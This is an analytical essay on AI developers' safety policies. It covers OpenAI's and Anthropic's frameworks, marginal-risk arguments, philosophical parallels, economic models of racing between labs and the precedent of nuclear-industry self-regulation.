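OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets strict requirements but allows the company to relax them. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which creates a new kind of threat, needs safeguards during development too.

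If another frontier developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It sets itself four conditions: it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also promises to share information showing that it meets the last condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism almost immediately.

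Staying more protective than a careless rival is easy. In the example, Model A would meet this condition with a success rate of 59%, since Model C's is 60%. The real protection comes from the condition about overall risk, which would allow the change if attackers compare models and forbid it if most of them only ask Model A. OpenAI itself judges which is the case, and it has a business reason to conclude that attackers compare models.

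OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the four conditions to this routine review, so a rival's careless release could make the committee more lenient without any public announcement.

The clause may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August, according to Constantin, it said it was rewriting the document. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, including a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to customers.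 OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework by late November, so it is unclear whether the new version will keep the clause.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It called the safety of frontier AI a global public good, and recommended some measures to the whole industry because they would achieve much less if only one company adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is vaguer than the policies of OpenAI, which lists conditions for lowering its safeguards, and Anthropic, which describes situations in which it would delay.

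### Karnofsky's case and the replies to it

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's main complaint about Anthropic's old policy is that it worked badly. He denies that Anthropic changed the policy because its models had become too dangerous to meet it. He thinks it worked badly partly because failing to show that a model is safe is very different from showing that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of someone building weapons with its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

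Anthropic calls this gap a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Laboratory studies could give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Karnofsky expects dangerous models to remain in this gap for a long time. He thinks a company that paused during it would look deluded and alarmist, while its rivals raised money and hired staff more easily.

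This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone else, but it doesn't show that a developer may go ahead when the evidence is ambiguous. The old policy put the burden of proof on the developer. When Anthropic couldn't show in 2025 that the risk was low, it added protections at what it calls a reasonable cost. Ambiguity became a problem for the policy because the next protections would be far more expensive. How much a company should spend to guard against a danger it can neither prove nor rule out depends on values as well as evidence.

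Williams and Freund are more hopeful about a pause. They think it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They don't think a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but defends the release will have the same effect. Karnofsky agrees that a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising one before anyone can know the political situation or the evidence.

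He also wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI has since paused some internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This counts somewhat against his prediction, but OpenAI acted after serious incidents with its own models, so a written policy may not have been the main cause.

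Karnofsky's second complaint is that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop developing and releasing models, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wishes it weren't under that pressure.

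Williams and Freund find this persuasive. They compare three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have left it behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that it added little risk even when it added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

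Dropping the promise doesn't remove the incentive they identify in the exception. A company that wants to justify a dangerous model by its low marginal risk still benefits from believing that its rivals' models are just as dangerous, and it knows much less about those models than about its own. The new policy may therefore make Anthropic's reports more honest about its own models but less reliable about other companies' models.

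Karnofsky's third reason is that people work better towards ambitious goals they can reach. He says he runs five kilometres faster when he is trying to beat his personal record than when he is trying to beat the world record. The old policy got many parts of Anthropic to cooperate on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. But when staff looked ahead to protection against state-backed attackers, they could only try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible".

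The new policy therefore includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with public goals that Anthropic considers difficult but achievable. This is a sensible way to organise work, but meeting an achievable goal may still leave a model too dangerous to release. The old standard was supposed to both guide the work and set a limit on risk. The Roadmap now guides the work, but no fixed limit on risk remains for the most capable models in the cases the appendix leaves out.

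As a partial remedy, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the Roadmap's goals. That would be an absolute commitment about effort instead of risk. A company can always keep such a promise if it is willing to pay, and outsiders could check it more easily than an estimate of catastrophic risk. But as the budget example showed, a fixed total doesn't ensure that the effort goes to the right hazards.

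A critic who replied to Karnofsky regards the change as a broken promise. The critic says Anthropic employees described the old policy more than a dozen times as an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. The critic had also warned that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and says staff dismissed the warning. Karnofsky now largely agrees with that warning. If Anthropic misjudged its own security this badly, there is reason to doubt its estimates of what its competitors can do.

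Williams and Freund also think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. They are less troubled than the critic, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They worry more that companies which copied the old policy will now weaken theirs without adding any of the new reports. They also say that if the underlying problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has, though they accept that the political climate makes this difficult.

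### How rivals can excuse one another

A marginal standard requires a developer to estimate what would happen without it, and small errors in this estimate matter a great deal. Suppose attackers would use a developer's model to cause expected harm of 100, and the developer estimates that they could cause 95% of that harm with rival models instead. It would conclude that releasing its model adds 5. If the true figure is 70%, the release adds 30, and the developer has underestimated its marginal risk by a factor of six because it was too pessimistic about its rivals.

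Developers have a motive to make this mistake, and outsiders often can't correct it. Karnofsky says some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. He may have good reasons, but nobody can check his claim without the names. Government institutes such as AISI already test models from several developers, so they could make the comparison. They would still have to predict how a rival would respond, but they wouldn't benefit from predicting the worst.

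Even honest estimates of the risk a developer adds can mislead when each developer assumes its rival's model will stay available. Imagine two companies with equally helpful models. The chance that someone will use one to cause a catastrophe is 5% if either or both are available, and zero if neither is. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would not reduce the risk. Their marginal risks add up to zero, although together they are responsible for the whole 5%.

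An auditor who examined each company separately would find nothing wrong, and would see the danger only by asking what would happen if both withdrew. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But a rival's risk is unavoidable only if nobody can persuade, pay or force the rival to reduce it. If two companies could agree to withdraw together, neither should treat the risk from the other's model as unavoidable.

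Small increases can also add up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and ten developers in turn release models that each raise it by a tenth of its current level. After the tenth release it is

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%

Each developer compares the risk after its release with the risk just before it, and finds only a small change. Even the largest increase, from the tenth developer, is less than a quarter of a percentage point. But after twenty releases the total risk would be 6.7%. If a regulator had limited the total to 1.5%, the fifth developer would have had to stop.

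A limit on total risk is unfair to newcomers, because the first four developers can use up the whole allowance. The regulator could divide the allowance among all developers, or require earlier developers to improve their safeguards when a new one arrives. Developers can't improve the safeguards on copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the risk from those copies stays in the baseline for every later comparison.

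A simpler safeguard is to fix the date of the baseline, so that a rival's later release can't make a dangerous model look harmless. In OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. For some novel weapons, Anthropic similarly compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

Both companies use these dates only to decide whether a model is dangerous. When OpenAI then decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it considers what rivals are offering now, so the baseline can rise again. It could avoid this by also estimating the risk against a fixed date and publishing both results. If rivals' models accounted for most of the danger, the marginal risk would be small but the risk measured against the fixed date would be large, and the public would know that the industry needed common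 rules.

The excuse that attackers could use a rival's model is weakest for the first developer to reach a dangerous capability. While its lead lasts, attackers have no equivalent model, so nearly all of the misuse it allows would not otherwise happen. This supports Anthropic's promise to hold itself to a stricter standard when it is clearly ahead. Anthropic limits that promise to models that could automate AI research, but the same reasoning applies to the first model that can help people make a dangerous pathogen.

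### If someone else would do it anyway

Philosophers discussed this kind of excuse long before AI companies used it. In a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover accepts that refusing has no direct benefit if a replacement would do exactly the same work. But he warns that people who argue this way tend to overlook indirect effects, such as how one person's example encourages others.

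Glover separately addresses the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred bandits arrive, and each steals one bowl. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover thinks it would be absurd if this made the theft acceptable, and he holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of every villager's loss. The ten developers who each raise the risk by a tenth are in much the same position as these bandits.

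Derek Parfit gave a harsher example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but the presses together cause agony. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts very wrongly, because each knows that together they inflict terrible suffering.

Parfit extends this to cases where one person's act makes no difference. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit replies that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes nothing worse by itself. Similarly, when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone, American courts have often held someone who negligently started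 one of them liable. On this view, neither of the two companies whose models jointly create a 5% risk is excused by what the other did.

But Parfit doesn't reject marginal reasoning in general. In the same chapter, he imagines that four people can save a hundred trapped miners. I could be one of the four, but if I go elsewhere, a fifth person will take my place and I can save ten other people on my own. I should go and save the ten. "Someone else will do it" is a good reason to leave a rescue to others, provided they really will. A developer can therefore use marginal reasoning to decide which safety work to do without accepting it as an excuse for causing harm.

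Anthropic argues that the world would be more dangerous without it, which isn't quite the gunman's excuse either. A closer comparison is George, a chemist in a 1973 thought experiment by Bernard Williams. George badly needs work, and someone offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but knows that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal.

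If only the consequences matter, George should probably take the job. Williams objected that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, and that George would have to act against his deepest convictions. Someone who agrees with Williams will want a developer to observe some absolute limits, even if a worse company takes its place. A consequentialist can let George take the job, but should ask for evidence that the laboratory works more slowly with him in it, since his need for the salary gives him a motive to believe that it does.

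## Hazards that rivals already have reason to address

A developer can leave safety work to others if they will do it. Competitors, customers and courts will bring about some safety work whatever the developer does, so its own effort prevents the most harm where those groups would leave a gap. Under this gap-filling rule, the developer values a unit of effort by how much harm it prevents once everyone else has responded.

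The rule often favours work on hazards to outsiders, which developers have no business reason to reduce unless the law or customers give them one. But to use the rule well, a developer has to know what its rivals are actually doing and how they would react if it did more.

### Ranking research by who would do it anyway

In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this reasoning to whole fields of research. He scored each field out of ten for how much it would help prevent a disaster at least as bad as human extinction. He gave one point to preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, and one to research on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar situations. His main reason was that companies already had a strong incentive to build reliable systems that understand their users.

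Critch gave eight points each to accountability and to interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. He thought most alignment research, which tries to make an AI system do what someone wants, dealt with one person and one system. He worried more about interactions among many people and many systems, which can easily harm someone who neither owns nor uses the systems involved.

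Another researcher, Rohin Shah, disagreed with the order. He had estimated about a 10% chance of an existential disaster from AI systems that don't try to do what people want, if nobody worked on the problem out of concern for the long-term future. He thought the chance was that low mainly because companies had strong reasons to solve the problem. But a 10% chance of disaster is still enormous, so further effort may be worthwhile even when companies already have a strong incentive.

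### What companies publish

Company papers offer a rough check on Critch's guess about incentives. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making large-scale accidents and misuse unlikely. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, read the titles and abstracts, and put each paper in the category it fitted best.

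| Research approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Building faulty models on purpose to study them | 1 |
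| Safety of many AI systems together | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be working against their developer | 0 |

Just over half the papers are about human feedback or robustness, the two areas where Critch expected companies to act anyway. None is specifically about the safety of many AI systems together, which he thought mattered more. Interpretability fits his account less well, because he rated it highly and companies still published a lot of it.

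Companies may have had good reasons to favour some kinds of safety research. Delaney and colleagues looked at whether each kind would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Interpretability research might help companies comply with rules that require them to explain automated decisions. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. The researchers left out the values of staff and leaders because they couldn't tell which research those values would favour, although all three companies they studied were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

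A 2024 review concluded that three approaches would probably progress slowly without outside money or effort: safety by design, the study of deliberately faulty models, and the safety of many systems together. It did not list the control of untrustworthy models, despite finding no papers on it. By August 2026, OpenAI had made its costly new monitoring of training runs compulsory. Companies can close a gap quickly once their own models cause trouble, so the 2024 list is a poor guide to what they neglect now.

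Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covered more organisations and a longer period. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to particular risks, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

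By this count, only 4% of company papers covered the selected high-risk subjects, compared with 6% of university papers. The differences between subjects are more informative. The percentages below are shares of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
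| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

As a share of their papers, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. Inaccurate answers annoy paying customers, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who never used the product. The theory of own and outsiders' hazards predicts this pattern, but the company counts are very small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

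Strauss and colleagues think companies study models too much in the laboratory and too little in use. They blame commercial motives and a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that companies neglect forward-looking research into the worst catastrophes, although competition should lead them to invest considerably in guarding against many kinds of accident. Both complaints could be right, because a company can publish many tests of its current models and still do little to prevent present harm to outsiders or future catastrophes.

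### Why papers are a poor measure of effort

A company may keep its best safety work private because attackers could learn from a paper how to get round a defence, or because competitors could use a method that makes models both safer and more capable. Sometimes the researchers don't want to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that several organisations, especially Google DeepMind, published less in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps for competitive reasons.

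Published papers may understate how much effort companies put into their own hazards compared with shared ones. Work on a company's own hazards often improves its product, which gives the company a reason to keep that work secret. It loses less by publishing work on a shared hazard, and it gains if rivals copy the method.

Much safety work is also not research, so paper counts miss it. Only four papers in the database that Strauss and colleagues built deal with moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. Paper counts also give a paper by two people the same weight as one that needed thousands of processors. A developer looking for gaps in its rivals' safety work would learn more from how often their models fail independent tests than from how many papers the rivals publish.

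### When a rival does less in reply

A gap can also open because someone else has started to fill it. In the budget example, two developers with 60 units each spent 40 on their own hazards and 20 on the shared one. Each does best when its effort on its own hazard equals the combined effort on the shared hazard. If its rival spends b′ on the shared hazard, its best reply is therefore

b = (60 − b′) / 2

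Suppose one developer moves ten units of effort from its own hazard to the shared one, raising its effort there from 20 to 30. Its rival's best response is to reduce its effort on the shared hazard from 20 to 15. Their combined effort rises from 40 to 45 instead of 50, so crowding out cancels half the increase. The rival moves the five units it withdraws to its own hazard, where they now protect it better than they would on the shared one.

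This matters less to outsiders than it seems, because each unit of effort on the shared hazard prevents less harm than the one before. The table shows how much outsiders gain from the ten units if every hazard starts with a probability of 10%.

| Where the ten units go | Rival's effort on the shared hazard | Fall in outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hazard, if the rival doesn't react | 20 | 11.6 |
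| Shared hazard, if it does | 15 | 7.2 |
| The developer's outsiders' hazard | 20 | 63.2 |

Outsiders keep more than 60% of the benefit even after the rival withdraws some of its own effort. They would gain far more if the ten units went to the outsiders' hazard, mainly because nobody has worked on it yet, but also because the rival has no effort there to withdraw.

Crowding out gets worse as the number of developers grows. If all n developers respond this way, only 1/n of any increase remains, which is a third with three developers and a fifth with five. Varian's result, in which one party's contribution made no difference to the total, is more extreme because the party that cut back could save the full cost of each unit. In the budget example, it can only move the unit to another hazard, where each additional unit is worth less than the last.

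A developer might try to exploit the same reaction by doing less. Suppose it moves all 20 of its units of effort from the shared hazard to its outsiders' hazard. If its rival responds by raising its effort from 20 to 30, outsiders' total expected loss falls by 55. If the rival stays at 20, that loss rises by about 31. Adding effort where there is a gap helps in either case, but withdrawing effort in the hope that a rival will take over puts other people at risk if the rival doesn't.

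### When a rival does more

For a weakest-link hazard, a rival gains by matching another developer's effort, up to the level the rival itself prefers, so one developer taking more care can lead others to do the same. A developer can also lower its rivals' costs of taking care by showing them that it works. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard, for instance, applies only if matching it costs about the same or less.

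Critch based much of his ranking on a political version of this idea. He wanted researchers to anticipate what the public and governments would demand of AI, then show that developers could meet those demands. Once everyone knows that a system can be fair or accountable, it is harder for a company to call the requirement impossible, and a regulator or a profession can turn it into a standard. Research in a neglected area can thus give rivals a new reason to act.

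Customers can also give rivals a reason to address a hazard. In Tsoy's model of AI supply chains, competing businesses that use AI generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer product helps a business partly by taking sales from its competitors, which adds to that business's profit but not to the industry's. But competition can also reduce investment, because firms with thinner profits gain less from each improvement. Customers create this incentive only for hazards they notice and care about.

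### Whether caution spreads

Slowing down is a different kind of safety effort because it also changes a rival's chance of winning the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms compete, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed.

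In the model, firms can expect to gain from AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they expect to lose but still race, because staying out wouldn't protect them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it. Subsidising every developer's computing power in the hope that some goes to safety is therefore much more promising in a small market than in a crowded one.

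The model also implies that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to be slower and safer, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. The firm's competitors should respond by slowing down too, plausibly because they have less need to hurry to keep up, and this can leave all the firms better off. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, since rivals would have little reason to slow down if the firm could quietly drop it.

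Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals may do the opposite. In his model, developers choose how much computing power to put into making models more capable, and arriving early improves their chance of a commercial prize. If one of them slows down a little, the others slow down too only when

Π / B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize, B is what a developer is worth without it, and N is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize will do. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and with five, more than fifteen times.

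When one developer falls behind, each of the others becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But in a crowded race, their improved chances also make speed more tempting, because a head start raises a competitor's chances most when those chances are close to even. The fear of losing the prize outweighs this temptation only when the prize is large.

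A big slowdown has more effect. In Gan's main scenario, three developers each use 50% of their computing power for capability research and together run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one of them almost stops this research, the other two cut back to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. If all three almost stopped, the risk would fall to 6%. So even with its rivals cutting back in response, one careful developer achieves 27% of the reduction possible if all three almost stopped. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose many of the other figures for illustration, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

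### Spending safety on speed

A rival can respond to safer technology by taking more risk, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study it in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft that models two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a safe but weaker version, or use a stronger version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both.

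Suppose the weaker version has a 2% risk of disaster and the stronger one 10%. A state thinks the extra strength is worth up to six percentage points of added risk. The stronger version adds eight, so the state uses the weaker one. Researchers then halve the stronger version's risk to 5%. It now adds only three points, so the state switches, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 5%. If the researchers had cut the stronger version's risk to 1%, the state would still have switched, but the risk to everyone would have fallen from 2% to 1%.

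If the state had been desperate enough to use the stronger version from the start, halving that version's risk would have cut the danger from 10% to 5%. Stafford and colleagues find that safety advances are more likely to reduce total risk when the competitors are more hostile to each other, largely because competitors who already take the worst risks can't respond by taking worse ones.

Gan finds a milder form of the same problem among companies. When he makes safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the developers kept the same speed. But they increase their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

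Risk compensation occurs only if fear of the hazard was holding the developer back. A developer that bears none of the loss from an outsiders' hazard never slowed down because of it, so a cheaper safeguard gives it no new reason to speed up. This is another reason to work on outsiders' hazards, though it is hard to get rivals to adopt the safeguard, since even a cheap one brings them no profit.

Cheaper computing power has similar effects to cheaper safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers divide computing power between performance and safety, and assume that better performance makes safety harder to achieve. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, the result depends on a number θ, which measures how quickly safety gets harder. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds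 of avoiding a disaster by

2^(0.5 − 0.5θ)

When θ is 0.5, the odds improve by about 19%. When θ is 2, they fall by about 29%, although the developer has spent twice as much on safety. In the second case, cheaper computing power makes a race between identical developers more dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues find that giving such resources to the more careful developer usually helps if that developer is much more careful than its competitors, meaning that it believes safety is much harder to achieve. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy to a single developer does work, because competitors can no longer keep up and the leader can concentrate on safety.

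### Model providers and their business customers

Crowding out also happens between a developer and the businesses that build on its AI systems. In Tsoy's model, both can collect data to train an AI system to avoid everyday errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice. The developer's data help every business but fit each one's task less well than that business's own data would.

Suppose each customer wants 10 units of useful safety data, and the provider's data are worth only the square root of the number of units collected. If the provider collects 25 units, they are worth 5 to each customer, who adds 5 more. If the provider collects 64, they are worth 8, and each customer adds only 2. The total is 10 in both cases, so the final product is no safer. Safety improves only when the provider collects more than 100 units, when customers no longer add any.

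This isn't necessarily wasteful, because with 20 customers, the provider's 39 extra units save those customers 60 units in total. But the provider recovers only part of this saving through fees, so it may stop investing too early, even when the customers would collectively be willing to pay for more. Tsoy finds that the provider has more incentive to invest when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each unit of text. He excludes catastrophic risks, so none of this shows that customers would make up for a provider's neglect of those risks.

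The provider can also leave safety work to its customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum safety standard that applies only to customers can make products less safe. Suppose a product earns 4 for each unit of safety, the provider and one customer split the earnings equally, and each pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, for a total of two.

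Now a regulator requires the customer to deliver at least 1.8. If the provider does nothing, the customer still makes a small profit by adding all 1.8 units itself, and the provider's profit rises from 3 to 3.6. The provider therefore stops its safety work, and the final product is less safe than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both parties avoid this and can leave both better off. Tsoy's model doesn't produce the backfiring effect, which he attributes to his different assumptions about costs and his explicit treatment of competition. It is therefore unclear how common the effect is in practice.

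A frontier developer should find out what safety work its customers can do before relying on them to do it. A travel agency, for example, can stop a chatbot from giving legal advice but can't detect whether the underlying model is hiding a dangerous skill.

### Weak incentives, inside knowledge and hard problems

The gap-filling rule can mislead a developer that treats any incentive as sufficient. For example, human feedback was the largest category of company papers, and training on people's ratings clearly improved the products. But people will find it harder to rate answers as models learn to do things their raters don't understand. Some proposed remedies, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, were still too undeveloped in 2024 to help with products on sale. A broad field can therefore have many papers but very little work on the part that matters most for future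 models.

The budget example also favours work on outsiders' hazards partly because it makes the shared hazard easy to reduce. If effort on the shared hazard works at a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.1, each developer spends about 31 units on it and much of the danger remains. When one developer then moves ten units there from its own hazard, the other withdraws fewer than two, and outsiders' expected loss falls by about 44, which is much closer to the 63 they would gain from work on the outsiders' hazard. So if loss of control is as hard to prevent as many researchers fear, a developer shouldn't neglect it just because its rivals are worried too.

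Rivals' incentives also don't matter for faults that only one company can find. No competitor will test another developer's unreleased model or repair its monitoring, however much it fears an accident. Nor can rivals supply evidence about how people use a company's product, because, as Strauss and colleagues point out, the company holds the conversation logs and incident reports that outside researchers would need. By contrast, Delaney and colleagues think universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability research, which doesn't require the largest models. If published papers are any guide, companies may be putting effort into work others could do that would be better spent on work only they can do.

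Finally, others may have left a problem alone because they couldn't see how to solve it. Delaney and colleagues say their counts can't identify good projects without some judgment of which approaches are promising. The budget example gives a rough idea of how much difficulty a developer should accept. Ten units spent on the outsiders' hazard would help outsiders more than ten spent on the shared one, unless effort reduced the outsiders' hazard more than 13 times as slowly. A developer that doesn't know how hard a neglected problem is can put a little effort into finding out.

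The rule is most dangerous when all developers follow it at once. Suppose both developers in the example moved their 20 units from the shared hazard to their outsiders' hazards, each expecting the other to keep working on the shared one. Outsiders' expected loss from the shared hazard would rise from 18 to 1,000, while their loss from the two outsiders' hazards would fall by only 173. A developer that wants to leave a shared hazard to its rivals should tell them first, and keep working on it until it can see that they have taken over.

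## When one company's accident damages the whole industry

A developer has more reason to worry about a rival's carelessness if customers and lawmakers will punish the developer for the rival's accidents. They may do so if they can't tell careful companies from careless ones. The companies then share a reputation, which any one of them can damage. But an accident can also help rivals, because customers may leave the company at fault and buy from them. The accident is a shared hazard if the harm to rivals is larger than this benefit, and a one-sided hazard if the benefit is larger.

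### Blame that spreads and customers who switch

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes two ways blame can spread. People may take one company's accident as evidence about how the whole industry works. Or they may suspect that companies differ but find it easier to treat them all alike. For example, when the US government couldn't work out which companies had filled certain toxic waste dumps, it made every chemical producer pay towards the clean-up.

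The effect on rivals can be large. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company with the faulty cars did.

Economists have studied the same question with bankruptcies. A bankruptcy can hurt rivals if investors suspect them of the same weakness (contagion), or help them by removing a competitor (the competitive effect). Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that competitors' shares fell by 1% on average. The fall was larger in industries with heavy debts and in those where companies' shares usually moved together.

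Lang and Stulz found, however, that rivals could gain in industries with few sellers. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* supports this. Lenders charged companies more for loans in the two years around a rival's bankruptcy, but the increase was smaller in concentrated industries. In *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, Cheng and McDonald found that airlines' shares rose when a competitor announced its bankruptcy, while railroads' shares fell.

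These bankruptcy figures don't transfer directly to accidents, because a company can go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. But customers can react to an accident in the same two ways. Suppose companies A and B have 100 customers each. An accident at A drives away 30 of its customers, and 15 of them move to B. If the accident also scares off 5 of B's own customers, B ends up with 110, but if it scares off 25, B ends up with 90. Even if B gains customers, it could still end up worse off if the accident leads to a new law that restricts both companies.

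A shared reputation also weakens a company's reason to be careful. Suppose an accident will cost an industry of five companies 100 in lost sales unless the company responsible buys a safeguard for 40. If customers would blame only that company, it stands to lose 100 and buys the safeguard. If they would blame all five equally, it stands to lose only 20 and doesn't. The other four would lose 80 between them, so they have good reason to make it buy the safeguard, or even to pay for it themselves. American nuclear operators and chemical companies both set up organisations to deal with this problem, with very different results.

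### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant contained the damage, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at how other dangerous industries had become safer.

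A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended a new safety organisation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Nuclear plant operators founded it as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman later recalled realising that an accident at any American plant would affect all the others. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," he said. The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this idea.

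The industry's leaders gave INPO both staff and real authority over how its members ran their plants and trained their workers, according to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a summary of a talk at Stanford University. INPO inspects plants with its own specialists and experienced people from other operators. These peers know what a well-run plant looks like, and their own employers would suffer if they missed a serious fault.

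Slides from a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe how INPO enforces its standards. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes. If an operator doesn't fix a problem, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Its pressure can lead to new executives or even a shutdown. Operators help to write the standards, but INPO has the final say. Some members challenged its authority in the first five years, but a review by senior executives left it with more power.

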